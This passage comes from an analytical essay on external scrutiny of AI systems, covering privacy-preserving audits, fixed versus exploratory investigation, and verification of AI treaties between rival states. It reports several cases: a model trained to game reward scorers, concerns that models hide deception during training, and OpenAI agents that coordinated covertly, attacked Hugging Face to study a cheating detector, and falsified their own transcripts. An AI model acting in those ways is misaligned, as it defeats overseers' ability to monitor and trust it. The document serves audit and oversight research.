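*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems*, a 2025 paper by Beers and Toner at Georgetown, proposes building on OpenMined's infrastructure. It bases its claim that privacy-enhancing technologies have reached "a new level of maturity" on two case studies, the Christchurch Call audits and the 2024 rehearsal. They were weak evidence for this, because the platforms controlled the data and the computation in the Christchurch Call audits, and the parties to the rehearsal had nothing to protect. OpenMined thanks Toner for guiding PySyft and her centre for early funding. The 2026 pilot makes the claim more plausible, at least for a small model on a single chip.

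The two case studies also rely on different guarantees. A system like the one at LinkedIn enforces output privacy and lets the company approve each query, but an auditor needs a contract, or a legal duty on the company, to be confident that the data is genuine. An enclave like the one in the rehearsal adds input privacy for both sides and some output verification. The auditor must still rely on the developer's promise that the tested model is the one it sells, unless the parties add commitments and extend the attestation to the public service. A regulator that adopted "privacy-enhancing technologies" without specifying which guarantees it wanted could get either set of guarantees.

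Wagh and colleagues propose a way to extend platform audits to many companies at once. Suppose five platforms each count how many of their users saw a particular extremist video. Each platform splits its count into shares and sends one to each of three servers, which use MPC to compute the total without revealing any platform's count. This could help researchers study how content spreads from one platform to another, which was one of the Christchurch researchers' aims for later work.

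The method needs at least three platforms that don't share their figures, and servers whose operators don't pool their shares. MPC provides input privacy, and letting each platform decide which queries to answer provides some flow governance. But a platform that wanted to look better could submit a count of zero, and the others couldn't tell. The system would still need contracts, inspections or penalties to keep the platforms honest. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) says that participants hope to build a global research network, which would make this problem larger.

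Trask, Messing and colleagues next plan to run enclave tests on clusters of many chips, because the largest models have more than a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fill at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, as in the pilot, and the computation would need more memory. All the connections between the chips would need encryption, and the timing leaks that worried the 2024 team would become a practical concern. Trask's group also wants to hide the model's architecture through "deferred execution", in which an evaluator writes instructions for the model without seeing the code that carries them out.

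Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to matter most for cybersecurity and for government evaluators. Governments are already building tests that would benefit from being double-blind. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with an American government centre. The questions cover procedures that could have useful or dangerous results, and a Scale executive said it was key that models had not encountered the questions before. Scale has already run the test on roughly 30 leading models. If it tested the proprietary ones through ordinary APIs, it has already sent the questions to their developers' servers in readable form.

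Other proposals would have auditors examine much more than a model's replies. Brundage and 47 co-authors presented AVERI's approach in "Frontier AI Auditing" in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier AI Auditing" sets out four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish.

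An enclave could protect only part of an audit like that. It could hide the prompts in a test of the model, and commitments could show that a log had not changed since the company recorded it. But to find out whether managers ignored a warning, an auditor has to read their messages and talk to staff, and can't do that without learning what the messages contain and what the staff know. For this kind of evidence, confidentiality agreements, supervised rooms and publication rules have to provide output privacy and flow governance. Input verification would depend on comparing documents and on penalties for hiding them.

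Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, wants outsiders to examine how developers train their models. As MINT Research describes the July 2026 proposal, Apollo worries that a model might develop a tendency to deceive partway through training and learn to conceal it before the final version, which evaluators usually test. Apollo proposes three levels of access. The first would give evaluators checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The second would add the training data and records of the model's behaviour, and the third would let evaluators review what the developer noticed and how it responded.

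Apollo would protect the developer by keeping the material on the developer's machines and limiting how much data could leave them. This is a form of output privacy, similar to the limits on bits discussed earlier. It does little to protect the evaluator, whose prompts would be on a computer that the developer controls. In one of Apollo's suggested pilots, which favours the developer even more, the evaluator would send its grading instructions and the developer would do the scoring. Without an attestation or a proof, the scores would be weak evidence in a dispute.

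Input verification is the hardest guarantee to provide for a training run, because a developer could leave out the checkpoint that behaved worst. The developer could reduce this risk by announcing a schedule before training began and publishing a cryptographic commitment to each checkpoint as it was saved, so that a missing checkpoint would leave a gap in the published record. The evaluator could then choose which checkpoints to open, but would still have to decide what to look for, and the answer to one question would often determine the next question.

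## Fixed questions and open-ended investigation

In a pre-specified query, such as the test of the 2% claim, the parties agree on the program, its inputs and the form of the result before anyone sees a result. In an exploratory investigation, the auditor chooses each step based on what the previous one showed. If 17 prompts drew harmful replies and the evaluator wanted to know why, it would have to explore, because nobody could know beforehand whether the cause was the training data, a faulty filter or a particular phrasing.

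A pre-specified query can also adapt to its results. For example, the parties might approve a program that rewords each prompt until the model gives a harmful reply or the program has tried 50 versions. Nobody knows in advance which versions it will try, but the query is still pre-specified because the rule for choosing them is fixed. A query becomes exploratory when a person can change the plan after seeing a result.

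### Why the protections favour fixed questions

The protections described so far work best for a computation the parties know in advance. A reviewer can only approve code that already exists. A zero-knowledge proof covers one fixed set of equations, and an attestation covers one fixed program. To limit leakage, the parties need to know how many results will be released and what someone could learn by combining them.

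In principle, the developer could approve every question an investigation might include before it begins. Suppose the evaluator will ask 20 yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answers so far. There is one first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and so on. The developer would have to review 1,048,575 questions, although the evaluator would ask only 20. In practice, the developer has to approve each question as it comes up, without knowing which questions will follow.

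Fixed questions also make models easier to compare. If every developer faces the same prompts and the same scoring rule, a regulator can compare one model's 1.4% with another's 3%. If the evaluator had followed different leads in each model, the difference might only reflect where it had looked. A fixed list also helps reassure the developer that the evaluator isn't using a safety audit to look for trade secrets.

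Fixing the question in advance also simplifies the statistics. Suppose the 1,000 prompts cover 20 topics, with 50 prompts each, and the model's true failure rate is 2% on every topic. There is about a 30% chance that at least one topic will show a failure rate of 8% or more. An evaluator who picked out that topic from the results and reported a dangerous weakness would be reporting noise. If the evaluator had named the topic beforehand, the chance of this false alarm would have been less than 2%.

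The main argument for open-ended investigation is that a fixed test can only find what somebody thought to look for. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI organised a cyberattack by leaving messages for one another in the storage of a software repository. A standard safety test would probably not have checked for that. Developers can also prepare for questions they expect, and a model may recognise a test that resembles earlier ones. An investigator who keeps changing approach is harder to prepare for.

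### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for broad access. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to defeat the model's safeguards, instead of guessing. It can also retrain a copy of the model to find out whether a refusal conceals a dangerous ability. It can use training data, documentation and the developer's own test results to decide where to look. The paper proposes technical, physical and legal protections against leaks. Its argument for access rests on what auditors can do with it, and the paper doesn't measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

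A year later, an experiment at Anthropic gave some evidence on this. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from the automated scorers used in training, even when this didn't serve the user. It had learned, for instance, that the scorers rated recipes higher if they included chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team, which had no training data and could only query the model through an API, did not find it.

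A fixed safety test would almost certainly have missed this objective, since few evaluators would think to count the recipes that contain chocolate. But the experiment can't show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference, because the losing team had neither. The training data also included documents describing the scorers' supposed preferences, and a real developer's files might contain no such clue.

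Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They trained small neural networks as automated auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could use, and how much of the target model it could see. The deeper levels of access revealed first the target model's scores and then its hidden layers, the successive stages of its computation, from the output back towards the input.

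| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor had to work out | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer had returned the model's answer to a different query | Whether a language model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
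| Measure | Average error (lower is better) | Detection score (higher is better) | Detection score (higher is better) |
| Effect of more queries | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 for larger auditors | Score rose, up to about 100 queries per model | Score rose by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of deeper access | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | The first visible hidden layer added 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

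The detection score is the chance that the auditor ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In the manipulation task, the developer replaced the model's answer with its genuine answer to a similar query that had the opposite result. An auditor who saw only a yes or a no could do no better than guess. The hidden layers helped because they still carried traces of the query the model had actually processed. This could help expose a developer who answers an audit dishonestly, but an average score of 0.69 is far from reliable. The classifiers also had only five inputs each, and the simulated developer did not try to forge the hidden layers.

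In the lie-detection task, more transcripts could partly replace access to the model's hidden layers. The auditor scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer who refused to reveal internal values could therefore offer more transcripts and lose only some of the audit's accuracy.

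The auditors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues had trained the auditors on models following an instruction to deceive. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when they tested the auditors on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has a harmful purpose. On one kind of lie, two of the models' auditors did no better than chance. More training examples usually made results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. So a high score on a known kind of deception is weak evidence that a model doesn't deceive in other ways.

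All three tasks began with a known question. Goyal and colleagues mention that others could use the same method to study what happens when auditors choose queries adaptively, but they didn't test this. Their results show how much access helps an auditor answer a given question. The Anthropic experiment is better evidence on whether access helps an auditor discover which question to ask, though its four teams are too few to measure how much it helps.

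### Claims about what a model lacks

Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objective and won't escape human control. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can't supply this evidence, however well designed. A model that hides an objective during tests produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective.

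They call an assurance fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile assurance may still be true. They also compare the access that 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments seem to presuppose with the access that outside evaluators can usually get, and call the shortfall an audit gap. Each of the seven instruments they examine most closely had a gap for at least one claim it covered. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, received the worst rating. They acknowledge that these ratings depend partly on judgement, because the instruments rarely specify what access an evaluator needs.

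Seth and Sankarapu's argument does not undermine the 2% claim. They accept behavioural tests as evidence of bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, and a failure rate on a particular set of prompts is also a claim about behaviour.

The argument is also strongest for a model that never reveals its hidden objective during testing. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it on one prompt in 1,000. It would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 prompts undetected, so a clean result should lower the evaluator's estimate from 10% to about 4%. If such a model would never reveal its objective, the estimate should stay at 10%. Testing can therefore help detect concealment, but the evaluator has no good way of knowing how often a deceptive model would reveal its objective.

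Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine the model's internal values as well. They suggest linear probes (simple detectors trained on those values), activation patching (swapping values between two runs to see which ones change the reply), and comparing the model before and after training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The results on unfamiliar lies suggest that probes would do worse in practice, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods aren't mature enough to close the gap alone.

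This remedy is compatible with fixed questions. A probe is a known computation, so it could run inside an enclave and release only the number of replies it flagged. But the count would include false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 replies were deceptive, a probe with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 95 of them, along with 999 honest replies. Somebody would have to read the flagged replies to tell which were deceptive, and what they found would determine what to examine next.

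### The Hugging Face investigation

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began an experiment that launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and the terms they worked under.

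The incident didn't trigger any reporting duty under SB 53, as Goyal and colleagues point out, and the investigation took place by agreement. It covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use within the company or intended for release?
2. What instructions had they received?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
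5. Did they actively conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resembled ones that METR had published in an earlier proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

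These questions were fixed much more loosely than the test of the 2% claim. No single program can work out what the key actions were. The researchers explored within an agreed boundary, reading transcripts, speaking to nine OpenAI researchers and asking for more data when something didn't fit.

OpenAI had planned a visit of two days, but invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all. Their understanding changed each time.

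| Visit | Transcripts | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little about how complete the data was to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | How the agents reasoned about ethical limits, and that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including the earlier ones | How the large joint projects developed, and that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

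The researchers found that transcripts were missing by comparing two sets of records. During the second visit, they took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. With the larger set of transcripts, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and believed that another six came from agents in the set.

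METR concludes that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of this size can't rule out a figure close to 95%, but it shows that the researchers ended up with most of the evidence. This kind of check is useful for verifying inputs where no commitments exist, although OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

According to the report, the agents worked out within hours how to generate correct answers to their tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also developed a way to make a transcript record one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such false records, all apparently small tests.

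The discovery of the false records is good evidence for open-ended work. The fifth question covered concealment from the start, but the researchers' first automated search for deception missed the falsification. They noticed it while following up an earlier search, and then wrote a new search for tampering. If they had run only the first search, or if OpenAI had ended the investigation after the planned two days, the report would have lacked one of its main findings. Cryptographic commitments wouldn't have exposed records that were false when they were created.

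The outside researchers couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The outside researchers could read what the agents had done, but they couldn't test an explanation by rerunning the events with different instructions, for example. OpenAI describes the model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

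Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents, to search and summarise them. It made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but couldn't rule it out.

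OpenAI had the right to redact anything non-public in the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 of the more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is better than an unexplained redaction, because the researchers had seen the missing material. Readers still have to trust the researchers, who admit that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

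Reactions differed over how independent the investigation was. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, called the arrangement an excellent precedent in a summary published under the report's title. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the researchers again. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

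The critics are right that OpenAI held the power. It chose the dates, controlled the data and could have stopped after the first visit. But the published report contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, and OpenAI supplied more data after the researchers had described their data as incomplete. The report also gives far more detail than an audit that releases only a score. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account.

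### What follow-up questions use up

Exploration makes the results less statistically reliable, even when everyone is honest. Suppose an evaluator is building a lie detector using a system that holds 1,000 replies, half of them lies. The system scores any set of guesses without revealing which replies are lies. The evaluator guesses at random and reverses all the guesses if fewer than half are right. After doing this 100 times, the evaluator takes the majority guess for each reply. These majority guesses will be right for about 60% of the 1,000 replies, but they would be right for only half of new replies because the evaluator has learned nothing about lying.

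Each score revealed a little about those particular replies, and the vote combined this information. Real analysts rarely guess at random, but they keep only the ideas that scored well, which has a similar effect.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout*. The analyst explores one set of data freely but can query a second set, the holdout, only through an interface. For each question, the system compares the answers from the two sets, with a little random noise added to the comparison. If they roughly agree, it returns the answer from the first set, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they disagree, the analyst has probably found a pattern that exists only in the first set. The system then returns the holdout's answer with noise added and deducts from a budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs a new holdout.

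In a simulation using data with no real pattern, an ordinary holdout made a worthless classifier look about 63% accurate, while the reusable holdout gave a figure close to the true 50%. The reusable holdout relies on differential privacy, which ensures that each answer hardly depends on any single record. This gives the analyst little opportunity to fit a theory to quirks in the data.

This protects the evaluator from false conclusions but doesn't protect the developer's secrets. Suppose a safety filter gives each message a risk score from 1 to 1,024 and blocks those at or above a secret threshold. An evaluator who had to submit all its test messages in advance would need up to 1,023 of them to find the threshold. If it could choose each message after seeing the result of the last, it would need only ten to learn the same 10 bits of information, because each answer would halve the range of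 possible thresholds.

An exploratory audit therefore needs two budgets, one for the reliability of its evidence and one for the disclosure of the developer's secrets. Adding new prompts can restore the first budget but not the second, because the new prompts still query the same model.

### Arrangements in between

An evaluator can do some exploring on mock data, as PySyft allows, but mock data contains only the problems that somebody put there. Mock transcripts written before July 2026 probably would not have included a secret message board. A public model is a better substitute for a closed one because its failures are real. The evaluator can look for a weakness in the public model and then submit a single fixed test for the closed one, though this approach will miss any failures that only the closed model has.

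Another option is to submit new code after each result. The Hugging Face team ran 12 automated searches over its final set of transcripts. At about 27 minutes per approval, as in the 2024 rehearsal, approving those searches would have added less than five and a half hours. But the researchers learned a lot from small follow-up questions, and approving 200 of those would have added 90 hours. The requests would also have shown OpenAI what the researchers suspected.

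To avoid the delays, the parties could approve an AI investigator that explores the material inside an enclave and releases only a short report. This seems premature, because in the July investigation people discovered some of the AI's mistakes by checking its work against the transcripts, which a sealed enclave would prevent. Like Clio's summaries, the report might also reveal secrets.

A reserve of unannounced queries is more promising. The parties agree on how many prompts the evaluator may send later and what form the results will take, but not on what the prompts will ask. Suppose the evaluator's exploration suggests that the model fails 10% of the time when a request takes the form of a play. The evaluator writes 100 new prompts of that kind and agrees to report a problem if the model fails on at least seven. If the true failure rate is only 2%, this test will raise a false alarm about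 0.4% of the time. If the rate is 10%, it will detect the problem 88% of the time. The reserve lets the evaluator turn a hunch into a fixed question that the developer can't prepare for.

Access can also widen when a model fails a test. For example, the evaluator might be entitled to read the harmful replies if there were 20 or more, and to examine the training data on weapons if a reply contained weapon instructions. The developer would reveal little as long as the model passed. However, a model that hid its behaviour well enough to pass would never trigger the deeper investigation.

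The parties could reduce this problem by choosing some audits at random for deeper investigation, whatever the score. If they chose one in ten, a developer that went through eight audits would have a 57% chance of at least one deeper investigation. They could also widen access when the evaluator shows that its data is incomplete. This is roughly what happened in the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI could have refused.

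### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with access closer to that of its staff. They can follow a lead without submitting a new program each time, and can ask the people who built a system what an odd result means. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's earlier work shows what such access can provide. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a later study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded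 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing. It would be hard to reach this conclusion from test scores alone, because it also depends on what the agents are allowed to do and who is watching them.

Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have extensive access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. An evaluator who depends on the company for workspace, data and future access may hesitate to publish something damaging. Only a few organisations can have people inside every company, so everyone could end up sharing their blind spots. In October 2026, Reuters reported a dispute over how much of the findings from independent reviews should be public.

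Embedding evaluators also gives up most of the secrecy that double-blind evaluations try to preserve, because only contracts and professional norms stop the evaluators from passing on what they learn. It exposes the evaluators' own work to the company as well. During its first visit to OpenAI, the Hugging Face team wrote part of a draft and supporting notes on the premises, and OpenAI sent them to the team afterward. A company in that position could read what its investigators suspected before they had finished.

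Some of the framework's tools still help in an open-ended investigation. A shared log can record which files the evaluators opened, and commitments made before they arrive can let them check whether the company has since changed its records. The evaluators and the company could also agree beforehand which kinds of findings the evaluators may publish without the company's consent. If the evaluators discovered a new kind of failure, they could write a fixed test for it and have outside evaluators run it on other companies' models without revealing the prompts to any of those companies.

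## Agreements between rival states

Two rival states might both prefer that neither deploy a dangerous AI model untested. If they agreed to this, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and producing that evidence might expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind.

### Why monitoring can prevent a deal

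States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find this puzzling because a treaty could often give rivals the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but this doesn't explain why states refuse to dispel that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

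In their model, state A monitors state B, which is tempted to arm in secret. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches B if it cheats. It has to be at least τₘᵢₙ, the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile for B. It also can't exceed τₘₐₓ, the level at which A would learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit B's weaknesses. A deal that relies on B's cooperation is therefore possible only if

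τₘᵢₙ ≤ τₘₐₓ

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose B would gain 3 by cheating undetected and lose 2 if caught. B has no incentive to cheat if 3(1 − τ) ≤ 2τ, so τₘᵢₙ is 60%. Suppose also that the deal is worth 4 to A, and that the military information A picks up is worth 10τ if A breaks the deal. A would then break it once τ passed 40%. No level of monitoring meets both conditions, so B goes on arming even though both sides would prefer a deal.

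Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspectors who examined that office or his palaces would have learned how to reach him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as a sign of guilt.

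Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how little equipment it had. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did limit large warships. These took years to build in plain view, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors.

These cases support the theory, but they don't show how often the trade-off was decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and other disagreements might have prevented some agreements even without the trade-off.

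### The step that structured transparency would change

The argument depends on a link between how well A can detect cheating and how much else it learns. Structured transparency is meant to weaken that link. If the leaked information in the example were worth 5τ instead of 10τ, τₘₐₓ would rise from 40% to 80%, and any level of monitoring between 60% and 80% would support a deal. Some information can still leak, as long as A gains less from it than from the deal. If nothing leaked, B could safely accept closer monitoring, so Coe and Vaynman's model predicts a deal however strongly B was tempted to cheat.

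Negotiators achieved something similar in the 1980s, before the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, but then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production site, with a form of output privacy: a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The negotiations also succeeded because Soviet leaders had concluded that their military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, which made the trade-off seem less severe to them.

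Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state has complied. Both states would have to trust this monitor, but one of them could infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. Structured transparency would replace the monitor with a computation that neither side's staff could read, though both states would have to trust the machine that ran it.

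Such a solution matters more for AI than for most technologies, because the same data centre can run a chatbot in the morning and military planning in the afternoon. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) cite structured transparency as a useful way to think about what cryptography can contribute. Their ideal is a system that lets a state prove that all its computations followed the agreed rules while revealing nothing else, though they expect real systems to fall short. They criticise earlier work, including Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), for judging the verification of AI politically infeasible without considering privacy-preserving technology.

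### A joint safety test under the five guarantees

Suppose states A and B agree not to deploy any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until it has passed a joint safety test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar treaty, with a computation threshold and audits overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. Now suppose B has trained a large model and wants to deploy it.

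For input privacy, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states would build, maintain and guard together. B's own data centre would produce commitments to B's code, data and weights. B would then send the encrypted files to the neutral centre, and A would send its secret test. A program there would check B's files against the commitments, run the test and release the result. This would protect secrets such as B's weights and training code, and A's questions about biological weapons, which could reveal how much A knows about them.

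In a commercial audit, the parties can rent cloud computing from a company neither owns. This is much harder for rival states, because every cloud company answers to some government. A jointly guarded data centre would avoid relying on a cloud company, but it would hold both states' most valuable models in one place, giving each state's spies a strong reason to break in.

Output privacy would ideally limit the result to a yes or a no. Separate answers about the model's size and its test score would give A more information than it needs. The program could report only whether the model met at least one of two conditions, being under the size threshold or passing the test. A "yes" wouldn't reveal which condition it met, but a "no" would reveal that B had a large model that failed, which A's military might find valuable.

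B would therefore want to take the test privately first and let A see the result only when B applied to deploy the model. Repeated private attempts could teach B what the test checks for, so the states would need to cap them. The number of submissions could also reveal the pace of B's research. To hide that pace, both states could submit the same number of encrypted files every month, using dummy files to fill any gaps.

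False alarms would be another danger. Coe and Vaynman's model doesn't include them, but they note that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying. If a safe model passed the test 99% of the time and B submitted 30 safe models a year, there would be a 26% chance of at least one wrongful failure each year, so the agreement would need a rule for retests.

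Input verification has to cover the training run as well as the model, because finished weights don't show how much computation produced them. B would have to commit to its training records as it created them, and the neutral centre would have to check that those records produced the submitted weights. B might disguise one large run as a thousand small ones, but Harack and colleagues think random checks would catch this. If examining any one piece would expose the whole run, checking 0.3% of all workloads would catch B 95% of the time.

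A also needs to know that the model B deploys is the one B submitted. A could test a public product through ordinary accounts, but it would have no such access to a model used by B's army.

B has to authenticate A's test too, since a supposed safety test might really measure how well B's model plans missile strikes. Harack and colleagues suggest making the testing infrastructure public and keeping only the test content secret. They also want researchers to develop meta-evaluations, which check whether a secret test does what its author claims. They accept that meta-evaluations may never be perfect, and a state that knows the public standards can prepare for them.

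Output verification is harder because attestation relies on the chip's manufacturer, and NVIDIA is American while Huawei is Chinese. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the full structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, so B couldn't rule out a hidden flaw that A's intelligence agencies had arranged. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't rely on either side's chips for a correct result, and A could show the proof to other governments in a dispute. But B would have to see the questions, so A would need new ones for every test.

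Flow governance would give each state a veto over the test program. State A could then keep state B's model off the market by never approving a test. A court or an arbiter could break such a deadlock in a commercial audit, but a treaty between states would need a default, such as allowing B to deploy its model if A had not supplied a test within 30 days.

B could also refuse to submit its model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. B's refusal would be stronger evidence if the test protected its secrets well, because an innocent state would have less to fear from the test than Iraq had from its inspectors.

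However, no court could make B accept a penalty. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players cooperate because each can detect and punish the other's cheating. The agreement would last only as long as both states preferred it to what would follow its collapse. If the neutral centre stood on B's territory, B might also be able to seize it, along with any files A had stored there. Harack and colleagues therefore treat the centre's location as a political decision that affects how each state views the risk of the other leaving the agreement.

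### Facilities that nobody declares

The five guarantees apply only to the models and records that B submits. If B trained another model at a secret site and gave it to its intelligence service, every commitment would still match and every proof would still be valid. Harack and colleagues explain that it is usually much easier to show that something exists than to show that it doesn't.

Counting chips can narrow the gap. The more of B's known chips are doing declared work, the fewer are left for secret work. But even a few undeclared chips may be enough to reach the treaty's threshold. Suppose B has a million AI chips and its declarations account for 95% of them. If each of the other 50,000 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could reach the threshold in 58 days. To stretch that to about ten years, B would have to account for all but 800 of the million. The count would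 also miss any chips made in a secret factory.

Satellites and other intelligence can help A look for hidden sites without B's cooperation. Large data centres are easy to spot, but Harack and colleagues assume that a state could train a model across many smaller ones. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are computing. If a spy found a secret site, A might hesitate to publish the evidence because that could expose the spy.

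Searching B's territory would bring back the original trade-off. To confirm that a military base contained no hidden data centre, inspectors might have to enter the base, and cryptography wouldn't stop them from seeing the weapons there. Structured transparency can therefore make it safer to check declared computations, but it helps much less with finding undeclared ones.

### What the proposals regard as ready

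In July 2025, Harack and colleagues assessed whether states could verify several kinds of agreement, both at that time and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
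| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The joint safety test falls under the regulation of data centres, where the predicted improvement is greatest. Some of its components already exist. Cryptographic commitments are a mature technology, and some leading AI chips have secure enclaves. Harack and colleagues say research is still needed on whether enclaves can withstand extremely sophisticated attacks, and on how to build a neutral data centre secure enough to hold state secrets.

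They also propose an alternative to enclaves, in which new hardware would record commitments to all the traffic on a data centre's network. They say that devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. But they say many questions remain about how difficult and expensive the method would be at scale, and how long it would take, so several months seems optimistic for a whole treaty.

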